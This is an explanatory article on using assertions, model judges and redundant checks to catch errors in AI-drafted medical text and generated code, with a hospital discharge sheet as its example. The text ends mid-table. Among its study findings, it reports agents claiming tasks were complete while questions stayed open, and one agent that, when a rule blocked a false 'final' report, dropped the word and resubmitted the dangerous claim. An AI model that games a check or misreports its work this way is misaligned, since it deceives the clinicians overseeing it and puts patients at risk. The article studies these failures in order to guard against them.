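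A failed assertion on generated text shows only that this output is unacceptable, not which line of code is faulty, so the program needs a plan for what to do next. Because a correct instruction can be worded in many ways, the assertion tests one property of the text, such as the dose, rather than its exact wording. The program first has to extract that property from the sentence.

### Five assertions for one discharge sheet

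Suppose the model drafts an instruction and cites its source in the patient's record. The source is a prescription for 5 mg once daily, but the draft is "Take 5 mg twice daily."

```python
dose, times = read_instruction(draft.text)                     # gives 5 and 2

assert dose is not None and times is not None                  # 1. format
assert 1 <= dose <= 20 and 1 <= times <= 4                     # 2. range
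assert (dose, times) == (order.dose_mg, order.times_per_day)   # 3. agreement
assert is_current(draft.source_id, draft.source_version)       # 4. cited source
assert supports(source_text(draft.source_id), draft.text)      # 5. support
```

| Assertion | Condition | Result for "twice daily" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Format | The sentence contains a dose and a frequency | Passes |
| 2. Range | Both values are possible for this medicine | Passes, because some patients do take it twice a day |
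| 3. Agreement | Both values match the current prescription | Fails |
| 4. Cited source | The cited entry exists and is the latest version | Passes, because the draft cites the right entry |
| 5. Support | The cited entry supports the sentence | Should fail, if the checker notices |

Format assertions are the easiest to write, and current models rarely fail them, but a valid format is weak evidence that the values in it are correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models answer questions from a supplied text by filling in a schema, a list of permitted fields and their types. GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.3 percent of its replies, but only 79.8 percent of its values were right, and fewer than half of its replies had every value right. These figures overstate the errors a hospital would see, because the models ran with little or no reasoning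 and the scoring was strict ("United States" counted as wrong where the answer key had "American").

The third assertion is the strongest that ordinary code can make here, and it always gives the same result for the same text. However, it depends on `read_instruction`, so a correct sheet may fail if that function can't parse "one tablet with breakfast and one with dinner".

The fourth assertion catches invented references and doses copied from last year's prescription, but it doesn't check what the source says. The fifth compares the sentence with its source, and it can also cover free text such as "Stop taking this if you feel dizzy." Code alone can't judge whether a source supports a sentence, so `supports` has to call a language model, which will sometimes be wrong. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*,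 tested a related check on 100 AI-drafted replies to patients at Stanford. Given similar past replies for comparison, the model found 59 of the 102 errors a physician had labeled, and 75 of its 134 flags were wrong. The standard was demanding, since a flag counted as right only if it matched the physician's choice among 59 error types.

A pass-rate assertion applies any of these checks to repeated drafts. If $N$ drafts from one record produce outputs $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the test passes when

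$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i \text{ passes}] \ \ge\ \tau$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 10 to 50 runs, with a threshold $\tau$ of 0.8 for a task that should succeed 90 percent of the time and 1.0 for a safety-critical task. Even with a threshold of 1.0, a test can easily miss a rare error in so few runs, so *AgentAssay* adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". For example, fifty passes in fifty runs are compatible with a true pass rate of 93 percent, so a hospital that requires 99 percent can't yet tell whether the system meets its requirement.

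*AgentAssay* estimates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. For complex agents that cost $5 to $15 per run, one regression check of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The hospital would pay far less because a discharge sheet needs only one short request.

### Assertions in tests and in operation

The same assertion can run in a test before release or on every real sheet before the patient gets it. In operation, the program has only the patient's record, but a test can also use other information, such as a pharmacist's list of the warnings that each test record requires. A pass-rate assertion belongs in testing or monitoring because it needs many sheets, and each patient gets only one.

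False alarms matter more in operation than in testing, because they delay a patient's discharge instead of wasting a developer's time. But a run-time check also protects the patient from errors that nobody thought to test for and from changes that the supplier made without notice. Engineers should write these checks as ordinary `if` statements, because Python skips every `assert` in optimized mode.

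### Tools for writing assertions

The first tools of this kind were for models that interpret video and sensor data. Kang and colleagues noticed that a car in a video would sometimes vanish for one frame and then reappear, so they wrote an assertion that flags this flickering. It works without knowing the correct answer for any frame. In four applications, including heart readings, each assertion took at most 60 lines of code, and 88 to 100 percent of the flags were real errors. The model was highly confident about some of these errors, so a check based on its uncertainty would have missed them.

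Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy Assertions*, applied the idea to programs built on language models. When an output fails a condition, their tool sends the model its earlier attempt with an error message and lets it try again. If the output still fails after the last retry, a hard assertion (`Assert`) halts the program, while a soft one (`Suggest`) logs a warning and continues. The hospital might use `Assert` for the dose and `Suggest` for sentence length. In one experiment, the share of quizzes in the correct format rose from 37.6 to 98.8 percent.

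Later tools also draft the assertions. *SPADE* (2024) generates them from the developer's prompt, and people used its public version more than 2,000 times. Some of the generated functions used ordinary code to check criteria such as "avoid unrelated ideas", a judgment that such code is poorly suited to make. Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *PROMPTEVALS*, collected 2,087 prompts from developers and used GPT-4o to write 12,623 criteria for them. They consider "no more than five highlights" a good criterion for a financial summary because it comes from the prompt and is easy to measure, but they find "the highlights should be specific" too vague. In a sample they reviewed, GPT-4o's first lists left out an average of 1.35 criteria per prompt, so a hospital can't assume a generated list is complete.

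### What can follow a failed check

| Response | In the hospital | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the output | The patient gets no sheet until someone writes one | Delay, or a patient who goes home without instructions |
| Regenerate | The model drafts the sheet again, perhaps with the error message | Time, and extra chances for a bad draft to pass |
| Use fixed text | "Follow the pharmacy label and call this number with questions" | The patient loses all personal advice |
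| Pass it to a person | A pharmacist corrects the draft | Staff time, much of it spent on false alarms |

Regenerating the text after a failed check takes the least effort and works well for random errors, but a deterministic model will return the same text for the same prompt. Retries can also weaken a check that sometimes misses errors. Suppose the model wrongly writes "twice" for a certain record every time, and a model-based checker misses the error in 10 percent of drafts, independently each time. If the program allows three attempts, the chance that the error gets through rises to 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. The program should therefore limit retries, log every failure, and pass the record to a person when the limit is reached.

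Regenerating also does not remove errors that no assertion checks for. If 1 percent of drafts double the dose, which an assertion catches, and another 1 percent omit a warning that no assertion covers, retries will remove the doubled doses, but about 1 percent of the final sheets will still lack the warning.

### The Charité radiology experiment

The most detailed test of run-time assertions in medicine comes from Charité, Berlin's university hospital. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) used 48 invented cases in which an agent had to summarize who knew about a finding, prepare notes for a tumor board (a meeting that plans cancer treatment), or update the status of a recommended follow-up. Of these cases, 43 had a second version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, one transfer letter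 put a collapsed lung on the left, although the department's own report had it on the right.

In October 2026, six models worked through all 91 versions under three sets of safeguards, for a total of 1,638 episodes. Two of the models were proprietary (GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5), and four had downloadable weights (Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3). With permissions only, the system checked access rights and input formats. The second setup added eleven fixed rules:

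- Every clinical statement cites a source, the source exists in the cited version, and the agent has access to it.
- The source belongs to the right patient and examination, and is current unless the agent marks it as historical.
- Records support any claim about a report's status, its visibility to others, or an event such as a phone call, and the event concerns the right finding.
- The recipient of a forwarded document has a role in the case.
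- The system rejects any type of status claim for which nobody has written a check.

The third setup added a model checker (Gemma-4-31B), which compared each entry with the sources for differences in certainty, negation and timing, and for contradictions and omissions. When an entry was blocked, the agent received the reason and could revise the entry up to twice. A separate program then compared the saved statements with a reference that three radiologists had agreed on. An error counted as high-severity if it could have immediate consequences for the patient's care.

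| Safeguards | Episodes with a high-severity error (95% interval) | Without misleading document | With misleading document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% (12.7 to 26.2) | 14.9% | 25.0% |
| Plus eleven rules | 16.7% (11.0 to 22.3) | 11.5% | 21.6% |
| Plus model checker | 13.2% (8.0 to 18.4) | 8.3% | 17.4% |

The rules alone lowered the rate by 2.8 percentage points, but their effect is uncertain because the interval runs from a fall of 6.1 points to a rise of 0.5. Adding the checker lowered the rate by another 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3), and the two together lowered it by 6.2 points (3.0 to 9.5). These figures are averages over the six models from an exploratory analysis, and no single model's results were precise enough to show an overall effect. The choice of model mattered more, with rates under permissions only ranging from 7.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1 percent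 for GLM-5.3.

Eminovic and colleagues sorted the errors into eight categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong patient, examination, side or lesion | The collapsed lung is on the wrong side |
| Wrong certainty or negation | "Embolism excluded", based on an older outside scan |
| Wrong report status | A preliminary report appears as final |
| Outdated information | The entry cites a version that the department has since corrected |
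| Improper disclosure | Someone outside the case receives a draft finding |
| Unproven event | "Examination performed", based only on an appointment |
| Omission | The tumor board notes leave out a suspicious mass |
| Unsupported completion | The agent reports the task as complete with a question still open |

Of the 502 high-severity errors, 30 percent involved wrong certainty or negation and 26 percent involved unsupported completion. More than half of the errors arose when the agent reported that it had finished, so a program that checks only the clinical entry would miss them.

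Most of the blocked actions were harmless, both with the rules alone (125 of 196, or 64 percent) and with the checker (404 of 595, or 68 percent). Half of the rules' false alarms came from the rule that rejects unfamiliar status claims. The agents could revise and resubmit, so their success rate did not fall. But in a hospital where a person reviews every block, the reviewer would find nothing wrong about two times out of three.

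Careless reading did not cause most of the remaining errors. Agents opened the misleading document in 83 percent of the episodes that had one, and they did so equally often whether they got the case right or made a serious error. Of the 268 seriously wrong statements in these episodes, 156 cited the misleading document. Requiring agents to read every document would therefore do little to prevent such errors, and agents can satisfy a requirement to cite a source by citing the misleading one.

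The same can happen with the discharge sheet. If a letter from the family doctor has "5 mg twice daily" and the draft cites the letter, the fourth and fifth assertions both pass. Only the third catches the error, because the hospital decided in advance that the prescription determines the dose. Rule-writers should specify which source has authority for each kind of fact, and flag any statement that another current source contradicts. Eminovic and colleagues also recommend flagging such conflicts and having a person confirm before a task is closed. Banning all outside documents would go too far, since in one of their cases the outside report was correct and the agent had to use it.

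### Can assertions add up to a specification?

A specification is a set of conditions, so enough assertions might seem to form one. If every required or forbidden statement for the discharge sheet had its own assertion, a draft that passed them all would be acceptable by definition. On this view, engineers could add an assertion after each new kind of failure until no new kinds appeared.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. It examines the written requirements for three agents (an airline assistant, a car's voice assistant and a medical-records assistant) and finds that fixed rules could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74 percent. Nearly all of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. When the requirements were only in the prompt,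 agents broke the enforceable ones in 20 to 78 percent of tasks. When code enforced them, agents broke none and completed at least as many tasks, probably because the error messages helped them find a permitted alternative.

An agent can obey every rule and still be wrong. Hong and colleagues were certain to find zero violations, because they counted only violations that their rules could detect. At Charité, where errors were judged against what radiologists considered correct, the rules removed only about one in seven serious errors.

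Some requirements depend on meaning that no rule captures. Hong and colleagues found four kinds, concerning tone, fabricated information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. For the medical-records assistant, rules could enforce only 34 of 57 requirements, and the researchers left ten of those 34 out of their experiment because writing the rules took medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each medicine. Engineers can sometimes substitute a narrower rule. For example, an airline could block compensation until the customer replies with exactly "compensation", but a customer who writes "I want my money back" would then get nothing.

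Checks can also miss errors in free text. The dose line might match the prescription while a later sentence wrongly tells the patient to take a tablet "morning and evening". The Charité program scored only structured statements, although most entries also had free text. The researchers searched the free text of episodes that had no serious error in their structured statements and found no serious errors there either, but they mostly looked for mistakes they already knew about.

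Finally, models can adapt to the check without fixing the problem. In one Charité episode, an agent wrote that a patient definitely had no pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), citing an older outside scan, and presented this as a final report. A rule blocked the entry because nobody had released a final report. The agent removed the word "final" and resubmitted, and the system saved the dangerous claim that the patient definitely had no embolism. Serious errors remained in 41 of the 170 episodes with at least one justified block. Developers can cause the same problem more slowly if they keep whichever prompt passes the most assertions. A sheet containing only the dose line passes all five assertions above, so this method could favor prompts that produce sheets without warnings.

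### Constraining the output

A common approach is to have the model fill in structured statements or choose from approved sentences instead of generating unrestricted text. Constrained decoding enforces the structure. At each step, the program sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero and rescales the rest. For example, if the frequency field allows only the numbers 1 to 4, the model can't write anything else there.

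Enforcing a schema guarantees the format of the output but not that its values are correct. In tests of small models, *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that enforcing a schema turned some invalid outputs into valid but wrong ones. These are harder to detect, and automatic retries don't fix them. A schema with no option for "not stated" can also force the model to invent a value. At Charité, all the scored statements were structured, and serious errors still occurred in 13.2 percent of episodes with every safeguard on.

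Approved sentences go further, because they can keep the model from writing the most dangerous words. A pharmacist writes "Take {dose} mg {frequency}" once, and ordinary code fills in both values from the prescription, so the model can't double the dose. The model might still choose which of 300 approved warnings apply to the patient, and code can check that every warning required for the medicine is there. The model could still choose poorly, or none of the sentences might fit the patient's situation, for example if the patient can't swallow tablets.

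If every sentence were fixed, the hospital could use a template program without a language model. It can instead use approved sentences for the parts of the sheet that cover doses, allergies and when to seek help, and generate only explanations in which a mistake would do little harm. The generated text still needs an assertion that rejects any mention of a dose or frequency, because otherwise "morning and evening" could reappear there.

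## When a second check adds evidence

Even if the hospital uses approved sentences for every dose, the generated parts of the discharge sheet still need checking, and every check misses some errors. The obvious response is to add another check. The miss rates of two checks can be multiplied only if the checks are independent. For example, if two model judges each miss 10 percent of errors and are independent, 1 percent of errors get past both.

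### Independence and repetition

Two checks are independent if knowing that one has missed an error doesn't change the chance that the other misses it too. Running the same assertion twice on the same sheet is only repetition, because both runs always give the same result. Most pairs of checks fall somewhere in between. If each check misses a fraction $m$ of errors, and their misses have correlation $r$, then

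$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

With $r = 0$ this is $m^2$, the product of the two miss rates. With $r = 1$ it is $m$, so the second check adds nothing.

| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Correlation between two checks matters most when each check is good. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, multiplying their miss rates underestimates how often both miss the same error. The estimate is 5.5 times too low when each check misses 10 percent of errors, and about 50 times too low when each misses 1 percent.

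Misses can be correlated even if no information passes between the checks. Suppose a judge catches every doubled dose except in records that use the abbreviation "o.d.", and those records contain 10 percent of the doubled doses. Two runs of the judge with different seeds draw their tokens independently, but both miss the same 10 percent.

### Redundancy and the Knight and Leveson experiment

Engineers use redundancy, or extra components that do the same job, so that a system can keep working when one fails. This works well for parts that wear out at random, but copies of a program all contain the same faults. Engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a voter compares the outputs.

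Knight and Leveson describe some early uses of multi-version programming in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. Swedish State Railways turned signals red if two programs disagreed. But redundancy doesn't protect against a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several components fail together. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

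Researchers tested whether separately written programs fail independently by having 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether radar reflections come from a threatening missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted version. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23, including those six, passed more than 99.9 percent of the tests.

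However, two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent (a figure implied by Knight and Leveson's test statistic). On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. Several others had overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make the same mistakes there. They don't blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. In a later study, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce these faults.

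Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the same kind of entry test. On a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the failing programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Even when two faulty programs were written in different languages, they often failed on exactly the same inputs (81 of 146 pairs).

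### Voting among repeated answers

A cheap way to get several versions is to have one model answer several times and take the majority answer. How much this helps depends on how each record's errors arise. Suppose the model writes "twice" by mistake in 10 percent of drafts for one record and in 60 percent for another:

| Share of single drafts that are wrong | Majority of 3 is wrong | Majority of 11 is wrong |
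|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% |

Voting nearly eliminates the error on the first record and makes it more frequent on the second. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University, found this pattern in school math problems with varying names and numbers. One small model repeatedly got a simple multiplication wrong when the fraction in a question about juggling balls was 2/7, and this one value accounted for about 82 percent of its failures on that type of question. As the researchers increased the number of votes, the remaining failures became more concentrated on particular inputs. Votes outnumber a mistake that appears in only a few answers, but when the same input usually produces the same mistake, the mistake wins the vote. (The researchers also use this concentration to estimate very low failure rates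 with fewer tests.)

Some arguments for repeated queries wrongly assume that each query's misses are independent of the others'. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), for example, multiplies the miss rates of separate queries and concludes that omissions fall exponentially with the number of queries. If each query misses 10 percent of the important items, five queries would together miss only one in 100,000. But if the model consistently treats a prawn allergy as a food preference, all five will leave it out.

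Correct explanations vary in wording, so the hospital can vote only on facts extracted from them. On causal and logic problems, *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) found that checking each candidate answer with formal rules was 3 to 27 percentage points more accurate than choosing the most common answer.

### A model checking its own work

A hospital could also have the model reread its draft and look for errors. This differs from a vote, because spotting a mistake can be easier than avoiding it. But if the model wrote "twice" because it misread the record, it may misread the record again.

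In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems. The models checked their own solutions, those of related models and those of models from other families. The study measured how much accuracy would improve if a program kept requesting new solutions until the checker accepted one. Suppose 80 percent of solutions are right, and the checker accepts 95 percent of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. About 88 percent of accepted solutions are then right, a gain of 8 points. If the checker instead accepts 90 percent of the wrong ones, the gain is only about 1 point.

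Self-checking gave the smallest gains, and checking by a model from another family gave the largest. More capable models were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or other models in their family. Self-checking may add little partly because newer models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for another pass to find. Qwen3 models checked their work in 96 percent of their answers. The study used open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the gains may differ for current leading models.

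Repeating the self-check may make it less reliable. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models became less likely to reject wrong answers over successive rounds, although the problems that reached later rounds were also harder. Self-checking can also happen by accident. In the Charité experiment, the checker was the same model as one of the six agents.

### A second model from another developer

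A model from another developer has its own training and its own quirks, but much of its training text may be the same. Several studies have measured how much the errors overlap:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.
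- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the vote often didn't select its answer.
- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy.
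- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine model judges from seven developers.

The 60 and 87 percent figures describe whether two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which matters for voting. The correlations instead describe how often models are wrong on the same questions, which is closer to the $r$ in the formula. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two by taking the cases in which at least one model in a pair is wrong and counting the share in which both give the same wrong answer.

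If the hospital's two checks each missed 10 percent of errors and had Chen's correlations, both would miss 8.2 percent of errors when the second check repeats the first, and 4.8 percent when it uses a different model. Another developer's model is therefore the better choice, but 4.8 percent is still almost five times the 1 percent expected if the checks missed errors independently. The models also need to be similarly good. When Chen took majority votes among every trio from 15 models on a hard test, the vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member.

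More judges soon stop helping. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation $\bar r$, they carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

For Kohli's nine judges, this gives the equivalent of 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of items and its best member on 71.8 percent. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The sample included many items on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings.

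A check that works differently can add more evidence than another model. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) planted faults in AI-written analyses of security flaws. Fixed rules found missing steps that a model judge overlooked because the surrounding text was fluent. *Grading the Graders* (2026) rates checks by how much they rely on something outside the model. A model's self-check is at the bottom of the scale and a formal proof checker is near the top, but the statement to be proved gets the lowest rating if a model wrote it. The hospital's comparison of the dose with the prescription has a similar weakness if a model extracts the dose from the sentence, because the model may misread it.

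### Yield and accuracy

A check can raise a system's accuracy, the share of released outputs that are right, without correcting any outputs. If the system withholds every doubtful output, accuracy rises but yield falls. Yield here means the share of all requests for which the system releases a right output.

Kohli's panel illustrates the difference. Suppose a system releases an answer only when all nine judges agree:

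| Rule | Released, out of 1,000 | Right | Accuracy | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1,000 | 720 | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Unanimous only | 319 | 290 | 90.9% | 29.0% |

The stricter rule blocks 251 wrong answers but also 430 right ones, and 29 wrong answers still pass with nine votes.

InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* (2026) reports a similar result from a benchmark of six stacked reliability layers. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but did not recover accuracy by correcting them. Deterministic checks did better than paid models, and the initial data extraction limited the yield of the whole pipeline. InfoQ recommends fixing extraction before adding checks, and replacing generation with lookups where possible. Microsoft (2026) describes a pipeline in which ordinary code copies known fields directly from the input and a unit test confirms that they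 match. This prevents copying errors without withholding anything.

Withholding a sheet with a wrong dose can still be the right choice, but the hospital needs to report both accuracy and yield. With 99 percent accuracy and a 40 percent yield, staff still have to write most of the sheets.

### Do dependent checks still help?

Many engineers would argue that perfect independence is an unreasonable standard, and a correlated second check is still better than none. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two checks' misses, adding the second cuts the miss rate from 10 to 5.5 percent. Knight and Leveson wrote that their result did not mean N-version programming should never be used, only that it may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts.

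The best evidence for this view comes from Ron and colleagues, who tried every possible group of three from their 48 programs. Majority voting cut the average number of failures per million tests by about two-thirds, from 387 to 131, and 68 percent of the groups had no failures, compared with 56 percent of single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged only about 0.3 failures, so a safety argument that multiplied the programs' failure rates would have underestimated the groups' failure rate by a factor of roughly 400. Groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, because at least two of their members usually had the same fault.

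Before multiplying the two checks' miss rates in a safety argument, the hospital needs evidence that one check is no more likely to miss an error when the other has missed it. It can run both checks on the same 1,000 drafts with known errors. If the judge misses 100 of them and the two checks' misses are independent, the other check should miss about 10 of those 100. If it misses 55, the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Even if it misses exactly 10, its true miss rate on errors the judge misses could be almost 18 percent, because the estimate rests on only 100 cases. Both checks together would then miss 1.8 percent of errors.

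The test also has to meet several conditions:

- The test should include real errors and count joint misses separately for each serious kind, so that good results on common errors don't hide a shared weakness such as "o.d."
- With three or more checks, the hospital has to count how often all of them miss the same error. Chen found that all 67 models in one comparison were wrong on 5.2 percent of math problems, more than twice what the correlations between pairs predicted.
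- The format should match real use. When Chen gave models 79 science questions as multiple choice, at least one was right every time. Without the answer options, all of them were wrong on 10.
- The test cases shouldn't share avoidable causes of error. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that one model's errors on different questions became linked when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples.
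- The hospital has to repeat the test after changing either check or the model that writes the drafts. If a pharmacist is the second check, the test should also show the pharmacist what the first check reported, since that may affect how carefully they read.

Once the hospital has counted the joint misses, it can use the measured rate and doesn't need to multiply the two checks' miss rates. Multiplying assumes that the checks are independent, and the hospital can't test that assumption when joint misses are too rare to count, which is when it would most want to multiply.

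## Generated code and generated safety analyses

Counting joint misses is necessary because each check covers only part of what can go wrong. If a check covers everything that matters about an output, the reliability of the tool that produced it is irrelevant. Aviation has long applied this principle to the software tools engineers use.

### Verifying the output instead of the tool

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, as one way to comply with its rules, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to qualify a tool, which means gathering evidence that engineers can rely on it for a particular job. A tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output, according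 to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informal paper from a user group called the Forum for Aeronautical Software. Projects typically don't qualify their compilers, for example, even though a compiler translates every line of the program, because tests of the finished software verify the result.

The effort of qualifying a tool depends on what an unnoticed error could do. A tool has to meet 76 objectives if it writes the most critical kind of airborne code and nobody reviews that code. Most tools only check software and have to meet 14 objectives, because they can miss an error but not introduce one.

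Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, points out that a team using an unqualified code generator can't reduce its testing. If a language model writes the code, the team saves time on writing but still has to do all the verification. Pothon adds that verifying the output has worked well for generators of configuration files and databases, because engineers can define the full content precisely. More complex code needs a combination of qualified tools and human review.

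This approach suits language models because engineers can't inspect how they work closely enough to trust them directly. It works for the dose line on the discharge sheet, since ordinary code can compare both values with the prescription, but it works for the list of warnings only if someone already knows which warnings the patient needs.

### What conventional checks show about generated code

Code is the most favorable case, because the usual checks apply whoever wrote it. Suppose the hospital asks a model to write a function that blocks any order above a medicine's daily maximum of 20 mg:

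| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The code is valid | Whether it does the right thing |
| Static analysis, which examines code without running it | The code is free of certain known mistakes, such as using a missing value | Whether 20 mg is the right limit |
| Tests | The function handles the tested orders correctly | All other orders |
| Coverage | The tests ran every line | Conditions that the code should contain but doesn't |
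| Formal proof | A stated property holds for every possible order | Whether the property is what the hospital needs |

Formal proof is the strongest of these checks. A tool translates the program and an assertion into logic, then either finds an input that violates the assertion or proves that none exists (sometimes only up to a limit on how often loops repeat). How plausible the code looks does not affect the result.

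*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei, 2026) presents FORGE, a system built on this idea. A language model drafts Java code from a plain-language description, and a chain of established modeling and proof tools checks the draft and guides the next one. Wei describes the resulting evidence as a step toward certification. Developers never have to read the formal models, which makes the method easier to adopt, but someone still has to confirm that the models match what the developers meant.

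The proof tool can also be wrong. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a widely studied tool of this kind, explains that an aviation project relying on the tool's verdict without checking it independently must qualify the tool under DO-330. Each release that changes what the tool can do may require requalification, which is a heavy burden for research software that changes often.

### Generated code that scores better than human code

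Generated code can do better than engineers' code on weaker checks, but this does not show that it is safer. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, compared generated functions with production code at the automotive supplier AUMOVIO. They used 822 functions, 574 in C and 248 in C++, and counted violations of rules inspired by the industry's coding standards. The best model averaged 1.22 violations per C function, while the engineers' code averaged 2.45.

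The researchers don't conclude that the model writes better C. Their checkers search for patterns in the text, such as a test that a pointer (a reference to a place in memory) is valid before the code uses it. The models put such tests everywhere. The engineers often left them out because another part of the program already guaranteed the pointer was valid, which a pattern search can't detect. The extra tests take up memory and make it harder to predict how long the code will run, and both matter in a car. In C++, where the rules depended more on the company's own conventions, the engineers did better, with 0.84 violations against 1.25 for the best model.

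The study didn't compile the functions or test whether they met their requirements, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used. Its main lesson is that a team that selects models by such a score may get more code that looks careful but is no safer. Nine AUMOVIO developers also used the assistant for two weeks, and only one reported that its code always followed the rules.

### What remains open after the code passes

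No check of the code can show that the engineers captured the requirement correctly. If the hospital's requirement is "no order may exceed 20 mg a day", a model could translate it in either of these ways:

```python
assert dose_mg <= 20                    # wrong: limits each dose
assert dose_mg * times_per_day <= 20    # right: limits the day's total
```

An order for 15 mg twice daily adds up to 30 mg a day but satisfies the first assertion. A proof tool could prove that the function never accepts an order that violates this assertion, and patients could still get an overdose. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT translated Lockheed Martin's written requirements into assertions, which ESBMC then checked against C code. The proof doesn't check the translation, so a person has to compare each assertion with the written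 requirement. Even an accurate assertion is inadequate if the hospital's requirement omits the lower limit for patients with kidney disease.

Tests can be based on the same misunderstanding. If the model that wrote the first assertion also writes the tests, it may list 15 mg twice daily as an order to accept. Every test then passes, with full coverage. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that a generator and checker from the same model family can share such blind spots, and recommend keeping test generation separate from code generation. Separation helps less if the requirement is ambiguous, since different models may misread it the same way, as the coding agents did with the smallest circle.

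The third problem is the volume of code to review. In automotive work, someone reviews every change, traces it to a requirement and checks it against the coding standards. If a reviewer can read 200 lines an hour (an invented figure) and a model writes 5,000 lines in an afternoon, the review takes 25 hours. The hospital can shorten the review by having the model generate less code. A single short function could read each medicine's limit from a table, and a pharmacist could check the table entry by entry.

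### Which errors tests can detect in optimization models

It is usually hard to state precisely how much a test can detect without knowing the right answer. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) does so for one kind of generated output, the optimization model. Such a model describes a decision as a quantity to minimize or maximize under a set of constraints, and a program called a solver finds the best solution. For example, a hospital might want the cheapest staffing plan with at least three nurses on every night shift.

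The tests are metamorphic relations that follow from mathematical theorems. For example, requiring more nurses can never make the cheapest plan cheaper. If the hospital requires no staff, the staffing cost should be zero. To check that the night-shift rule is present, a tester can require 1,000 nurses when the hospital employs only 40. A correct model then has no solution, so if the solver still returns a plan, the rule is missing or wrong.

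Li and Hai ran the tests on 326 correct models and on 6,947 copies with one planted change each. The tests raised no false alarms on the correct models. An earlier method, which flags a model if its answer changes too little, raised false alarms on 54.9 percent of them. How many planted changes the tests caught depended on whether they had a declared structure, meaning a trusted list of the constraints that the model should contain:

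| Planted change | Caught with a declared structure | Caught without one |
|---|---|---|
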